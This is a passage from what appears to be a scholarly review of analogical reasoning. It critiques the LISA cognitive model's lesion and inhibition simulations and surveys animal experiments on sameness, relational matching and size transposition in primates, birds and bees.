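Hummel and Heaton present each result as one set of activation traces, without a success rate. LISA includes random noise, so a second run could turn out differently. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. So one success in one run is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Sixteen successes in 16 runs would raise that lower limit to about 83%, and 40 in 40 to about 93%. The original LISA paper did give counts for some simulations, in sets of 16 runs.

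This probably matters little for the stick task, where the models without mapping have a misleading match of four features against none. It could matter for the coffee maker, where the gaps are as small as one feature. Running the published code a few hundred times and counting the outcomes would check this.

The hand-coded features are a bigger limitation. The same people designed the model, the tasks and the features, and they did not preregister the simulations, so readers can't tell how many versions of the feature lists preceded the published ones. A more convincing demonstration would generate many random feature lists that meet the same conditions (objects uninformative, one misleading match, one correct pair) and report how often each model succeeds.

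The simulations also contain no measurements from animals. One version is called the Cat and one task features a chimpanzee, but neither animal was tested on these tasks, and none of the model's settings come from animal behavior. Hummel and Heaton call their comparisons with particular species speculative. The Cat version shows what would happen if a cat's mind were like LISA without relations, but it doesn't show that a cat's mind is like that.

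### Double dissociation

The relations-only model passed the stacking task and failed the stick task, and the mapping-only model did the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have long favored it as evidence for separate abilities. If a patient can do one task but not another, the second task may simply be harder. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone can't explain both. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that each task has its own component in the brain and that each patient has lost a different one.

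Artificial networks have shown that this conclusion doesn't always follow. Some patients have more trouble reading abstract words than concrete ones, and others have more trouble with concrete words. In 1995, David Plaut studied a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no component for either kind of word. Damage to the connections leading in from spelling harmed mostly abstract words, and damage to the part that helps the network settle on a meaning harmed mostly concrete ones. In individual cases, however, equal amounts of random damage in the same place could produce either pattern. A researcher who saw this double dissociation in just one patient of each kind could easily infer two components that didn't exist.

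*Commentary on Thomas* lists this network among several that offer an alternative to separate components. In another case, some patients struggled only with regular English past tenses and others only with irregular ones, which some researchers took as evidence that the brain has separate mechanisms for rules and for words. Networks that process all verbs in a single system offer another explanation. Some modelers doubt these demonstrations and argue that fully distributed networks can't produce a true double dissociation.

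Hummel and Heaton know which parts of LISA they changed, so they don't have to infer its components from the double dissociation. The result therefore confirms that the two parts do different jobs in the model. Plaut's warning applies when they go on to call relations and mapping independent capacities of human cognition. To support that claim, they would need people or animals with one ability but not the other, and even clear cases in both directions would be open to other explanations.

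Nick Chater suggests a better standard. He argues that a double dissociation can't reveal separate components by itself, but that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of models can't reproduce it. For example, patients with phonological dyslexia read most familiar words but struggle with made-up ones, a pattern that is hard for some kinds of network to reproduce. By this standard, Hummel and Heaton have covered only a small class, one model with parts missing. Their case would be stronger if very different systems, including some that learn their own features, also failed the coffee-maker task whenever they lacked relations or mapping.

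### Damage by degrees

Setting a learning rate to zero is drastic damage, whereas most brain damage, ageing and development change abilities gradually. LISA's developers have modeled these gradual cases by adjusting its settings partway and comparing the results with human data.

| Group | Setting changed | Values | What the model matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with frontal degeneration | Learning rate for mapping; inhibition in the recipient | 0.9 → 0.4; 1.0 → 0.4 | Errors concentrated on one type of verbal analogy |
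| Patients with temporal degeneration | Share of feature connections lost | 0.1 → 0.75 | Errors on every type |
| Younger, middle-aged and older adults | Inhibition | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 96% of the variance in mean response times |
| Children aged 3–4, 6–7 and 13–14 | Inhibition | 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 | 97% of the variance in mean scores |

Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues (2004), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning*, tested seven frontal patients, five temporal patients and ten healthy people on 24 verbal analogies. The patients had frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a form of dementia that can begin in either the frontal or the temporal lobes. In one analogy, "play" is to "game" as "give" is to either "party" or "take". The right answer is "party", but "give" is more strongly associated with "take". Frontal patients did disproportionately badly on problems like this, where the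 wrong answer has the stronger association. Temporal patients did worse than healthy people on every type of problem.

Hummel and Holyoak had proposed that the prefrontal cortex does the rapid learning that mapping requires, so they had reason to expect frontal damage to impair mapping. To test the idea, Morrison and colleagues gave LISA a set of word pairs in memory. When the wrong answer had the stronger association, the set held four examples of the wrong relation and two of the right one. They ran each type of problem 40 times with each group's settings. Weakening only the mapping rate, or only inhibition, did not reproduce the frontal patients' pattern of results. Frontal patients are therefore a poor counterpart to the relations-only model, which loses only mapping.

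The patient groups are small, and the modelers did not model the patients' other test. In that test, patients saw two pictures, such as a man restraining a dog and a tree restraining a dog, and chose what in the second picture "goes with" the man. Both groups chose the tree less often than healthy people did, and more often chose something that looked like the man, such as a boy.

Later studies also found that frontal damage harms analogical reasoning, but they don't show that it does so in LISA's way. *Distraction during relational reasoning* (Krawczyk, Morrison and colleagues, 2008) compared frontal patients with temporal patients and healthy people, and found that the frontal patients often picked an answer related in meaning over the one that fit the relation. A much larger study from 2025, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested 247 patients with damage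 on one side of the brain. Those with frontal damage did worse on analogies than those with damage further back, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Frontal patients also did worse than healthy people on deductive reasoning, so the problem is not specific to analogies. LISA has nothing that corresponds to left and right, so it makes no prediction about the difference between them.

The study of ageing, *Relational Integration, Inhibition, and Analogical Reasoning in Older Adults* (Viskontas, Morrison and colleagues, 2004), used a simpler task. Its 31 younger, 36 middle-aged and 27 older adults saw two pairs of cartoon people, who differed in sex, height, width and clothing color. They had to judge whether the two pairs showed the same relations on one, two, three or four of these traits, and ignore the rest. Older adults made more errors however many traits they had to compare.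 As the number of traits rose, middle-aged and older adults slowed down more than younger adults.

Lowering LISA's inhibition produced similar slowing, and the model accounted for 96% of the variance in mean response times. That fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by far the largest effect in the data was that everyone took longer when there were more relations to check (an effect size of 0.61, against 0.07 for the extra slowing with age). Almost any model that checks relations one after another would reproduce that effect. Viskontas and colleagues also describe a rival theory, that older people process everything more slowly, but did not fit it to the same data.

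*A computational account of children's analogical reasoning* (Morrison, Doumas and Richland, 2011) models an experiment in which children compare two scenes. One scene might show a cat chasing a mouse and the other a boy chasing a girl, and the child has to say who in the second scene corresponds to the cat. Some versions add a second relation (a dog chases the cat, which chases the mouse), and some add a distractor that looks like the cat. Three- and four-year-olds did worse with either addition and worst with both. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds ignored the distractor and had only a little trouble with the second relation. Changing only the amount of inhibition in the model reproduced all of these results, with 40 runs for each type of problem and age group.

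The modelers needed a different change for 61 three- and four-year-olds in Hong Kong, who did better than American children on the problems with two relations but were just as distracted by lookalikes. More inhibition would have helped with both, so the modelers kept inhibition at 0.6 and replaced chases(dog, cat) and chases(cat, mouse) with a single relation that has three roles. This needs three bindings instead of four, which puts less strain on working memory, and it fit the Hong Kong children's results better. They suggest that these children have more practice with verbs and relations. That's plausible, but it gives the modelers a second thing to adjust, and they have no independent evidence of how either group of children represents a chase.

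Each inhibition setting is a value that makes the model fit one task, not a measurement of a quantity in the brain. The settings for a 75-year-old and a three-year-old are both 0.6, but the tasks differ, so the shared value doesn't mean that the two have equal inhibition.

Other models can also be tested against these kinds of data. *Context, cortex, and associations* describes a network that learns verbal analogies from experience, and it too draws on evidence from development and brain damage. Morrison, Doumas and Richland discuss another rival model, by Leech, Mareschal and Cooper, in which a relation is just a change from one state to another. Analogy is then a kind of priming, in which one change makes a similar change come to mind more easily. Morrison and colleagues object that researchers have had difficulty finding such priming in adults, and that even children reason about relations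 more flexibly than priming allows. These objections are reasonable, but they come from other experiments, not from how well LISA fits this one.

An advantage of the 17 simulations over these studies is that nobody adjusted a setting until the results matched, because mapping is either on or off. A drawback is that the results don't have to match any real-world observations.

### One missing part, or less of everything

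The graded models suggest a different account of how humans differ from other animals. In LISA, inhibition keeps bindings apart in working memory, selects what to think about next, makes the units in the recipient compete, and enforces one-to-one mapping. Changing the level of inhibition therefore affects both the ability to hold a relation together and the ability to map it, even though relations and mapping may be separate parts of LISA. This weakens the argument that symbolic thought took so long to evolve because it needed two unrelated mutations. A gradual increase in inhibition could have improved both abilities at once if the units for relations and the connections for mapping already existed.

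In the 1997 paper, Hummel and Holyoak explained differences between species by capacity rather than missing parts. They noted that chimpanzees trained to use tokens can solve simple analogies but not the harder ones that adult humans solve, and attributed this to a smaller working memory. To show how much capacity matters, they gave LISA a problem modeled on one that children begin to solve at about age five. LISA succeeded on 2 of 16 runs when it could hold only one statement at a time, and on 12 of 16 when it could hold two.

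They also tried chains of introductions. In one situation, Abe introduced Bill to Charles, and Bill introduced Charles to Dave. In the other, Alice introduced Barbara to Cynthia, and Barbara introduced Cynthia to Doris. LISA matched all the people correctly only if it could process both introductions together, which takes six bindings. With a third introduction in each chain, it needed nine, which is more than they think people can manage.

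The two accounts predict different failures. An animal without relations should fail even the simplest relational problem whenever the objects' features suggest the wrong answer. An animal with relations but little capacity should pass problems with one relation and fail those with more, and it should do better when the experimenter removes distractors. Three- and four-year-olds follow the second pattern. They can appear to lack relations on problems with two relations and a lookalike, but they handle one relation much better when nothing distracts them.

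At the lowest capacity, the difference disappears. An animal that can keep only one binding active at a time would register that the toy is smaller and then that the box is larger, but never both at once. It would behave just like the Balint's version of the model, even if its brain had everything else a relation requires.

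## Testing animals on sameness and matching relations

Researchers use experiments with animals to find out which species have relations or mapping, and these experiments have relied heavily on one relation, sameness. Penn and colleagues report that, by 2008, researchers had repeated tests of sameness more often than any other test of relational learning.

Formally, same(x, y) is a multi-place predicate, because x and y can be any two objects. Unlike in larger-than(x, y), however, both objects play the same role, so which is which doesn't matter. An animal might therefore need only a property of the whole pair, such as uniform(pair), which takes one argument.

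### Three tests and their shortcuts

In a same/different test, an animal sees two items and learns to respond one way if they match and another way if they don't. In matching-to-sample, it sees one item, the sample, and then has to choose the same item over a different one. In the non-matching version, it has to choose the different one. Relational matching-to-sample uses pairs of items. If the sample is two identical shoes, the animal should choose two identical apples over an eraser and a padlock. If the sample is an eraser and a padlock, it should choose a cup and a paperweight over any identical pair.

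An animal trained with only two items can memorize what to do with each, so researchers then test it on items it has never seen. In some experiments, they also reward every choice during this transfer test, right or wrong, so that the animal can't learn the answer from the rewards. Even with these new items, the animal can still use several shortcuts to pass the test.

| Shortcut | Where it works | How to block it |
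|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: choose the item seen a moment ago | Matching-to-sample | Use new items in every choice, as relational matching does |
| Repeated features: choose the pair that has something in common with the sample | Relational matching | Put one of the sample's items in the wrong pair |
| Variety: match a varied display to a varied one | Same/different and relational matching | Give both choices the same amount of variety |

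Variety is the hardest shortcut to block, because identical items always have less of it than different ones. Researchers often measure it with Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of the display that each kind of item makes up. A display of identical items has an entropy of 0 bits, however many items it contains. If all the items are different, a display of two has an entropy of 1 bit, a display of four has 2 bits and a display of sixteen has 4 bits.

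An animal can solve relational matching by judging how varied the sample is, then following a learned rule such as "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety". Penn and colleagues call the first step chunking, because it reduces a relation to a single quantity and discards its parts. This requires only binding, since the animal attaches "varied" or "uniform" to a display, much as the cat attaches "can be walked on" to a table.

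Even an animal that does represent same(shoe, shoe) doesn't need mapping to pass, because it only has to match "same" with "same", and it doesn't matter which shoe corresponds to which apple. Going by the four versions of LISA, the relations-only model should pass. Success at relational matching is therefore at most evidence that an animal represents relations, not that it can map them.

### The case for a difference of kind

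Penn and colleagues argue that animals solve same/different tests by detecting how varied the items in a display are. Pigeons and baboons find these tests much easier with 16 items in each display than with two, which makes sense if they are detecting variety but would be odd if they were comparing items one by one.

Their clearest example is a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues with two baboons and two people. All four learned relational matching with arrays of 16 icons and transferred it to new icons. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons, which hardly affected the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. Two identical icons still have an entropy of 0, but two different icons have only 1 bit, compared with 4 bits for the 16 different icons in training. The baboons could pass with three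 or four different icons (about 1.6 to 2 bits), so they seem to have put the boundary between "uniform" and "varied" at around 1 bit, whereas most people count any variety as "varied".

Penn and colleagues also argue that animals don't connect sameness in one task with sameness in another. They cite a study in which baboons first learned to judge whether objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and not food. The baboons then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or both were not. They eventually learned the rule, but they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right with new pairs. Someone with a general idea of sameness should need far fewer.

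The best evidence for animal analogy at the time came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, whom the psychologist David Premack had taught to use plastic tokens as a simple language. In 1981, researchers reported that she could complete analogies between shapes and judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests of the shape analogies showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of color and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because each changed two features. "Two features changed" is again a one-place predicate of a pair. Counting changes doesn't explain the padlock and the can opener, but nobody had replicated that result, and Sarah had handled the objects many times.

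Penn and colleagues concluded from cases like these, and from others involving space, causes and social life, that only humans reason about roles and about relations between relations. They call this the relational reinterpretation hypothesis. On this view, pigeons and chimpanzees differ from each other only in degree, such as in how many items and trials they need.

Several of the commentaries published with the article accept the gap but explain it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) attribute human abilities to an inborn capacity for relations and a symbol system that can express them. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether external symbol systems, such as language, produce the gap. Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) attribute it to working memory, specifically the ability to form and re-form bindings between internal representations. This is closer to Hummel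 and Heaton's position, although Hummel and Heaton credit far more species with dynamic binding.

Other commentaries question the evidence. Wasserman argues that animals may lack the right early experience. Gardner objects that in virtually all of the cited comparisons between children and chimpanzees, the tester could have unintentionally cued the subject. If so, children might do better partly because they are better at reading human testers.

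In the target article, Penn and colleagues answer the argument from language by saying that reasoning about higher-order relations would help a tool-using ape surrounded by scheming rivals, even if it could not tell anyone its thoughts. Language could then be one of several pressures that favored relational thinking. This argument shows only that relational thinking could have come before language. In their reply to the commentaries, they keep their claim of a gap between human and animal minds and conclude that their view is closer to Darwin's than those of many of their contemporaries.

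### Chimpanzees and their tokens

The dispute about symbols depends heavily on an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*. Hummel and Heaton call the same animals symbol-trained. Both descriptions are fair, because the three chimpanzees had never learned a language-like system but had learned to use tokens for numbers and for "same" and "different". They chose a heart-shaped token when they saw two similar objects and a diagonal bar when they saw two different ones.

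*Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001) gives the scores for these three chimpanzees, for Sarah, and for a fifth chimpanzee that had neither kind of training.

| Animal | Earlier training | Correct on relational matching |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | Language-like system | 81% |
| Three chimpanzees | Tokens for "same" and "different" | 91%, 81% and 84% |
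| Fifth chimpanzee | Neither | 53% |

The tokens were absent during the test, and the experimenters rewarded every choice. The four trained chimpanzees matched relations from the first set of objects onward. The fifth chose at about chance, although he matched single objects correctly 70% of the time.

Thompson and his coauthors suggest that a pair of shoes and a pair of apples each made the trained chimpanzees think of the heart token, so the chimpanzees could match heart to heart. If so, the tokens turned relational matching into ordinary matching, and binding alone is enough, because heart(pair) has one argument.

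Learning a label isn't always enough for relational matching, however. Macaques learned to choose a circle for identical pairs and a triangle for different ones, and applied the labels correctly to new pairs, but they still couldn't match one identical pair with another. Thompson and his coauthors think the difference is that apes perceive the relation even without tokens, while macaques do not. Four infant chimpanzees had failed relational matching, but they spent less time handling a second pair of objects if it showed the same relation as the first. Adult macaques spent 52% of their looking time on a pair showing a new relation, no better than chance, but 60% on an object that was physically new.

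This supports a difference between apes and macaques, but not necessarily in how they process relations. A uniform pair may seem less novel after another uniform pair, which requires only sensitivity to variety.

Christie and Gentner (2014) stress that chimpanzees have passed relational matching in as few as 32 trials, but only with symbolic training. Other apes don't seem to need it. According to Penn and colleagues, a 2003 study by Jennifer Vonk found that three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-item version with no symbol or language training.

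### Baboons that draw a sharper line

Work with monkeys after 2008 weakened part of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's case. Fagot and Parron (2010), in *Relational Matching in Baboons (Papio papio) With Reduced Grouping Requirements*, started six baboons on pairs of adjacent color patches. The baboons learned the task with one set of colors and transferred it to further trials. Two touching patches of the same color look like a single plain object, so an animal could solve this task by treating each pair as one object, either plain or two-colored.

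Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, used pairs of separate shapes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, the sample pair disappeared when the baboon touched it, and two new pairs appeared. Six of the 29 baboons learned the task, and five of those transferred it to new shapes, even when the wrong pair contained one of the sample's shapes, which rules out matching by repeated features. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, also found relational matching in capuchins, the first evidence of it in a monkey from the Americas.

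An animal that succeeds with two-item pairs may still be matching by variety rather than by relation. In Fagot's 2001 experiment, baboons had to match a sample with 1 bit of variety to an array with 4 bits. When the choices are also pairs, a sample of two different items and the correct choice both have exactly 1 bit, so a baboon that has learned to notice the small difference between 0 bits and 1 bit can match them by variety.

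A later experiment, reported in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (Flemming, Thompson and Fagot, 2013), separated the two explanations better. Baboons and people did a matching task that could be solved either by amount of variety or by category. Both species treated arrays as "different" even when their variety fell halfway between the "same" and "different" displays, or closer to "same". This contradicts the claim that only humans draw a sharp line between no variety and any variety.

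An animal can sort displays sharply into "uniform" and "not uniform" without representing the relation of sameness between particular items. The baboons' results count against the idea that they used a graded measure of variety, but a one-place predicate for "uniform", bound to each display, would still explain them.

### Crows without training on the task

A study Wasserman co-wrote gives some support to his suggestion about experience. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues trained two hooded crows to match single cards by color, shape and number of items. They then showed the birds cards with two items for the first time. In the size phase, for example, a crow might see a sample card with two squares of the same size, then choose between a card with two circles of the same size and a card with two circles of different sizes.

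Each session mixed 12 relational trials like this one with 36 identity trials, in which the correct card physically matched the sample. The experimenters rewarded every choice on relational trials but only correct choices on identity trials. Each phase lasted eight sessions.

| What varied | Crow 1, first session | Crow 1, all sessions | Crow 2, first session | Crow 2, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
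| Size | 75% | 73% | 92% | 76% |
| Shape | 92% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Color | 58% | 61% | 75% | 72% |

The first session of the size phase is the best test of spontaneous matching. The crows were right on 20 of 24 relational trials between them, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. Learning from reward is still possible to a limited extent. On identity trials, the correct card also showed the same relation as the sample, so every reward there also favored relational choices. (Smirnova and colleagues' text gives crow 2's first-session averages as its averages for all eight sessions. The table above follows the scores they list for each phase.)

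Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, list several weaknesses. The crows might have heard or smelled the live mealworms in the cups, or moved quickly from a wrong cup to the right one. No second observer checked the scoring. Hearing or smelling the worms can't directly explain the relational results, because both cups contained worms on those trials. An opaque screen between the bird and the experimenter rules out the kind of cueing that worried Gardner. Automating the test could fix the other problems.

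Dymond and Stewart repeat a stronger objection from Vonk, that the crows may have followed a simple rule about the whole card. In the color phase, each card had either one color or two, so the birds could match "two-colored" with "two-colored". In the size phase, a card with different sizes always had the large shape on the left, so the birds could learn it as a single pattern. Matching cards in this way again takes only binding. Vonk suggests varying the number of features that the sample and the choices share. Dymond and Stewart describe one such control, in which a sample with two shapes of one color would appear with choices that differ in both shape and color.

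Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots also match relations without training on the task. These studies show that animals can pass the test without language or tokens, though Smirnova and colleagues warn that crows may not process the pairs as humans do.

### Ducklings and bees

Ducklings need even less training. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) let newly hatched ducklings imprint on a pair of moving objects that were either alike or different. When offered two new pairs, the ducklings tended to follow the one with the same relation. Dymond and Stewart consider this experiment simpler and arguably much better controlled than the one with crows. But a duckling that imprinted on a uniform pair can pass the test just by preferring uniform pairs, so binding is enough, as it was for the crows. The result is evidence that an animal can pick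 up a property like uniformity without rewards.

Honey bees can solve ordinary matching-to-sample. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained free-flying bees in a Y-shaped maze with a sample at the entrance. Some bees had to choose the arm that matched the sample, and others the arm that didn't. The bees took about 60 trials to learn the task, compared with about three for a simple association, and then chose correctly about 75% of the time, including with patterns they had never seen. Bees trained to match odors could also match visual stimuli. According to the review *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, honey bees are the only insects known to learn sameness and difference.

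Animals can solve matching-to-sample using familiarity, which isn't tied to one sense. So although the transfer from odors to sights looks like evidence of a sense of sameness that isn't tied to one kind of stimulus, which Penn and colleagues say animals lack, familiarity could also explain it.

In a 2022 study, Martin-Ordas tested wild bumblebees on a spatial matching task adapted from one used with children and apes. The bees chose by spatial relation, even when another choice looked more like the object they had learned about. Hummel and Heaton find it tempting to conclude from her 2023 work that bumblebees respond to relations between objects, at least if the objects are close together. But a bee could see two nearby objects as one pattern, and representing a position in a familiar pattern takes only a one-place predicate. To show that a bee represents the relation itself, an experiment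 would have to vary both objects and the distance between them.

### A network that learns sameness without a relation

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the bee's brain that can do what Giurfa's bees did. Its main part represents the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the insect brain where associations form. They contain many neurons called Kenyon cells, which respond to odors and sights. In real bees, these cells respond up to 50% less when a stimulus repeats, and the effect lasts several minutes.

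The network works like this in the maze:

1. At the entrance, it sees the sample, say a blue card. This activates some of its 5,000 Kenyon cells.
2. Inside, it looks at one arm at a time. If the arm is blue, the same cells respond again, but at only 0.7 of their earlier strength. If the arm is yellow, other cells respond at full strength.
3. Six inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells. Their threshold is high enough that only a new stimulus makes them fire.
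4. When they fire, they suppress the output neurons for "go", which compete with those for "no-go". If "go" wins, the network enters the arm. Otherwise it looks again at a randomly chosen arm.
5. After the network enters an arm, reward or its absence changes the strength of this inhibition.

The last step follows a short rule. When the inhibitory neuron and the "go" neuron are both active, the inhibition changes by

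Δw = −0.03 (R − 2/3)

where R is 1 if the network gets a reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the task is to match. Entering a yellow arm after a blue sample earns nothing, so the inhibition rises by 0.02, and the network becomes less likely to enter any new-looking arm. If the task is not to match, entering the yellow arm earns a reward, and the inhibition falls by 0.01. Entering the blue arm changes nothing in either task, because the inhibitory neurons are silent.

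The network therefore learns either to avoid or to approach whatever is new. The inhibitory neurons respond to the total activity and not to which cells are active, so this rule transfers to colors and patterns the network has never seen. When Cope and colleagues froze the learning in this pathway, transfer disappeared. The direct connections from Kenyon cells to the output neurons could still learn, but only about the stimuli used in training.

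The full model learned at about the same rate as real bees and transferred at similar levels. It doesn't explain how a bee's brain would find the right threshold, because Cope and colleagues chose one that only new stimuli would cross. But it shows that a system can pass the test without a predicate for "same". The system hardly needs binding either, because it looks at one arm at a time and "new" can apply only to whatever is in view.

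The model also makes predictions that could separate familiarity from a relation:

- Transfer should work across senses, as in Giurfa's experiment, if the inhibitory neurons add up the Kenyon cells' activity whatever caused it.
- Performance should drop as the delay between sample and choice grows, because the weakened response recovers. Cope and colleagues report that bees do have this limit, whereas capuchins do not.
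- Bees should start with a preference for new stimuli, of which Giurfa's data show some signs.
- The network should fail at relational matching with new items, because both choices are equally new.

The capuchins' results suggest that animals with larger brains have other ways of matching, but these need not involve relations. An animal that simply remembers which item was the sample has bound "sample" to that item and can choose it again much later.

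### Tests that go beyond visible sameness

Dymond and Stewart argue that relational matching would fall short of human analogy even if animals passed it without shortcuts, because the relations it tests are visible in the items. People also apply relations that the items don't show, such as "dog" meaning the same as the French "chien". In a 1982 study by Murray Sidman and colleagues, rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose one color when shown a horizontal line and another when shown a vertical line. Only the children could then choose the matching line when shown a color. Researchers later reported success with a sea lion, but as of 2016 nobody had replicated it.

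The children and the monkeys clearly differed, but the experiment isn't a clean test of relations. An animal could have earned every reward in training by learning a one-way habit, "if horizontal, choose red", even if it can also represent relations.

A better test of mapping uses a scale model. In experiments by Valerie Kuhlmeier, Sarah Boysen and colleagues, seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a small model of a room or enclosure, then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. When a wrong first choice meant no reward, six of the seven did better than chance. Penn and colleagues point out that each miniature hiding place looked like the real one, so a chimpanzee could match the two objects. One chimpanzee found the food after seeing only the miniature hiding place, without the model. Binding and a memory for pairs of objects would be enough to solve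 the task this way.

Kuhlmeier and Boysen then made all the hiding places look alike, so that only their positions could help. Two of the seven chimpanzees still did better than chance. A general solution needs relations to describe where each place is relative to the others, and mapping to match the places in the model with those in the enclosure. But the four positions stayed the same throughout, so the two chimpanzees might have learned four pairs of positions over many trials. Penn and colleagues suggest moving the hiding places at random on every trial. Memorized pairs would be useless, and a chimpanzee that still found the soda would have to match one layout to the other.

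## Testing animals on order and comparison

Both objects play the same part in sameness, so an animal can often use a property of the whole pair instead of the relation. "Larger than" looks harder to replace in this way, because its two roles differ. Researchers test it in two main ways. In a transposition test, an animal learns, for example, to choose the larger of two objects, and then has to choose from a new pair. In a transitive inference test, it learns which item wins in each of several overlapping pairs, and then has to choose between two items it has never seen together. Many animals pass both tests, but researchers dispute whether they need a relation to do so.

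### Two explanations of transposition

The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler trained chickens to choose the lighter of two grays. He then offered them the darker of those grays with one darker still. The chickens again chose the lighter gray, although it had never brought them a reward. Köhler concluded that animals respond to a pair as a unit. In a passage that Kuenne (1946) quotes in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*, he held that the colors' role depends "not upon their absolute qualities, but upon their places in the system".

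In 1937, Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could make the same choice without comparing anything. On his account, reward builds up a tendency to approach the rewarded size, and lack of reward builds up a tendency to avoid the other. Both tendencies spread to similar sizes and weaken with distance. The animal chooses whichever object has the higher net strength, which is approach minus avoidance. Kuenne gives the approach tendency as

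E = A e^(−cXᵈ)

where A is its peak, X is the distance from the rewarded size on a logarithmic scale, and c and d set how fast it falls. Avoidance follows the same kind of curve around the unrewarded size.

Suppose an animal learns to choose a square of 160 cm² over one of 100 cm². Its tendency to approach peaks at a strength of 100 at the larger square, and its tendency to avoid peaks at 60 at the smaller one. Each step in size multiplies the area by 1.6. Both tendencies fall to 80% of their peak one step away, 41% two steps away and 13% three steps away (d = 2). These values are illustrative, not Spence's own.

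| Size (cm²) | Approach | Avoidance | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 41.0 | 48.0 | −7.0 |
| 100 (unrewarded) | 80.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 160 (rewarded) | 100.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| 256 | 80.0 | 24.6 | 55.4 |
| 409 | 41.0 | 8.1 | 32.9 |
| 655 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 11.7 |

When offered 160 and 256, the animal chooses 256, even though 160 earned it food. Its avoidance of the small square has shifted the peak of the net strength toward larger sizes, an effect called peak shift. When offered 62 and 100, it chooses 100. Both choices look relational, but when offered 256 and 409, it chooses the smaller square, the reverse of its choice in training. At sizes much farther from the training pair, all the strengths approach zero and it chooses at random.

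Spence trained chimpanzees to choose a 160 cm² square over a 256 cm² one. *A Test of Stimulus Generalization Models* (Harris, 1967) reports that when they were shown squares of 100 and 160 cm², they chose the smaller only 53.3% of the time. Chimpanzees following a rule of "choose the smaller" should have done much better. The numbers above, mirrored for training on the smaller square, give a near tie of 55.4 to 52.0. In other early experiments with rats and chimpanzees, relational choices of size also fell toward chance as the test pair moved from one step to five steps away from the training pair.

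Kuenne looked for the same decline in children. She taught 44 of them, with mental ages from three to six, to choose the smaller of two squares, then tested them on pairs one step and five steps away in size. Nearly all chose the smaller square in the near test. In the far test, none of the seven children with a mental age of three did so reliably, compared with 27% at four, 50% at five and all 14 at six. Every child who had stated the rule aloud before the final questioning passed the far test. Kuenne took this to mean that words come to control the choice, but the children who stated the rule were also older, and whatever helped them grasp it may also have helped them state it.

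### Where the gradients fail

Spence's account depends heavily on the shape of the curves. If avoidance peaks at 40 instead of 60, the net strengths of the 160 and 256 squares become 68.0 and 63.6, and the animal no longer transposes to the larger square. Since nobody measures the curves first, almost any result on a single near pair fits some version of the theory.

It does firmly predict that an animal trained to choose the middle of three sizes will keep choosing that exact size in a new set. According to Harris, Gentry and colleagues found in a 1959 experiment that monkeys chose the new middle size instead.

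Choosing the middle square still doesn't require a relation between objects. Michael Zeiler proposed in 1963 that an animal learns the ratio of the rewarded size to the adaptation level, an average of the sizes now in view and those it saw before. With training sizes of 100, 160 and 256, the average (on a logarithmic scale) is 160, so the rewarded ratio is 1. The new sizes are 160, 256 and 409. If the current display has a weight of 0.9, the average moves to about 244, and the animal should choose the middle square, whose ratio of 1.05 is the closest to 1. With a weight of 0.3, the average is about 184, and the animal should choose the old square. Harris points out that the weight can't be known before seeing the data. But "about average for this display" is a property of one object, like the one detected by the "smaller than its neighbor" detector that could have solved the stacking task.

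Pigeons provide stronger evidence against the gradients. In *Multiple-pair training enhances transposition in pigeons*, Lazareva, Miner and colleagues (2008) trained birds to choose the smaller or the larger circle in one, two or three pairs. They picked test pairs for which the gradients predict fewer relational choices with more training pairs. Instead, relational choices rose from 47% after one pair to 52% after two and 64% after three, though someone who knew the rule would do far better. An earlier experiment, *Transposition in pigeons* (Lazareva, Wasserman and Young, 2005), found the same trend. Its birds also transposed more when the two test circles differed greatly, which existing relational theories did not predict either. A later paper by Lazareva, Young and Wasserman, *A three-component model of relational responding in the transposition paradigm*, treats both reward history and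 the relation between the circles as influences on the choice.

*Size is relative* (Brown, Hurly and colleagues, 2022) reports the test in its most natural setting so far, a mountain valley in Alberta. The researchers offered 16 wild male hummingbirds two artificial flowers, one of 25 cm² and one of 9 cm². One held 25% sugar solution and the other 5%. After each bird had learned which size was better, the researchers gave it a pair of empty flowers, one of them a new size. Each bird took four tests, and the birds made the relational choice in 45 of the 64 tests (70.3%).

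| Better flower in training | Test pair | Relational choice | Birds making it | Net strengths from the gradients above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium, large | Large | 12 of 16 | 55.4 against 52.0 |
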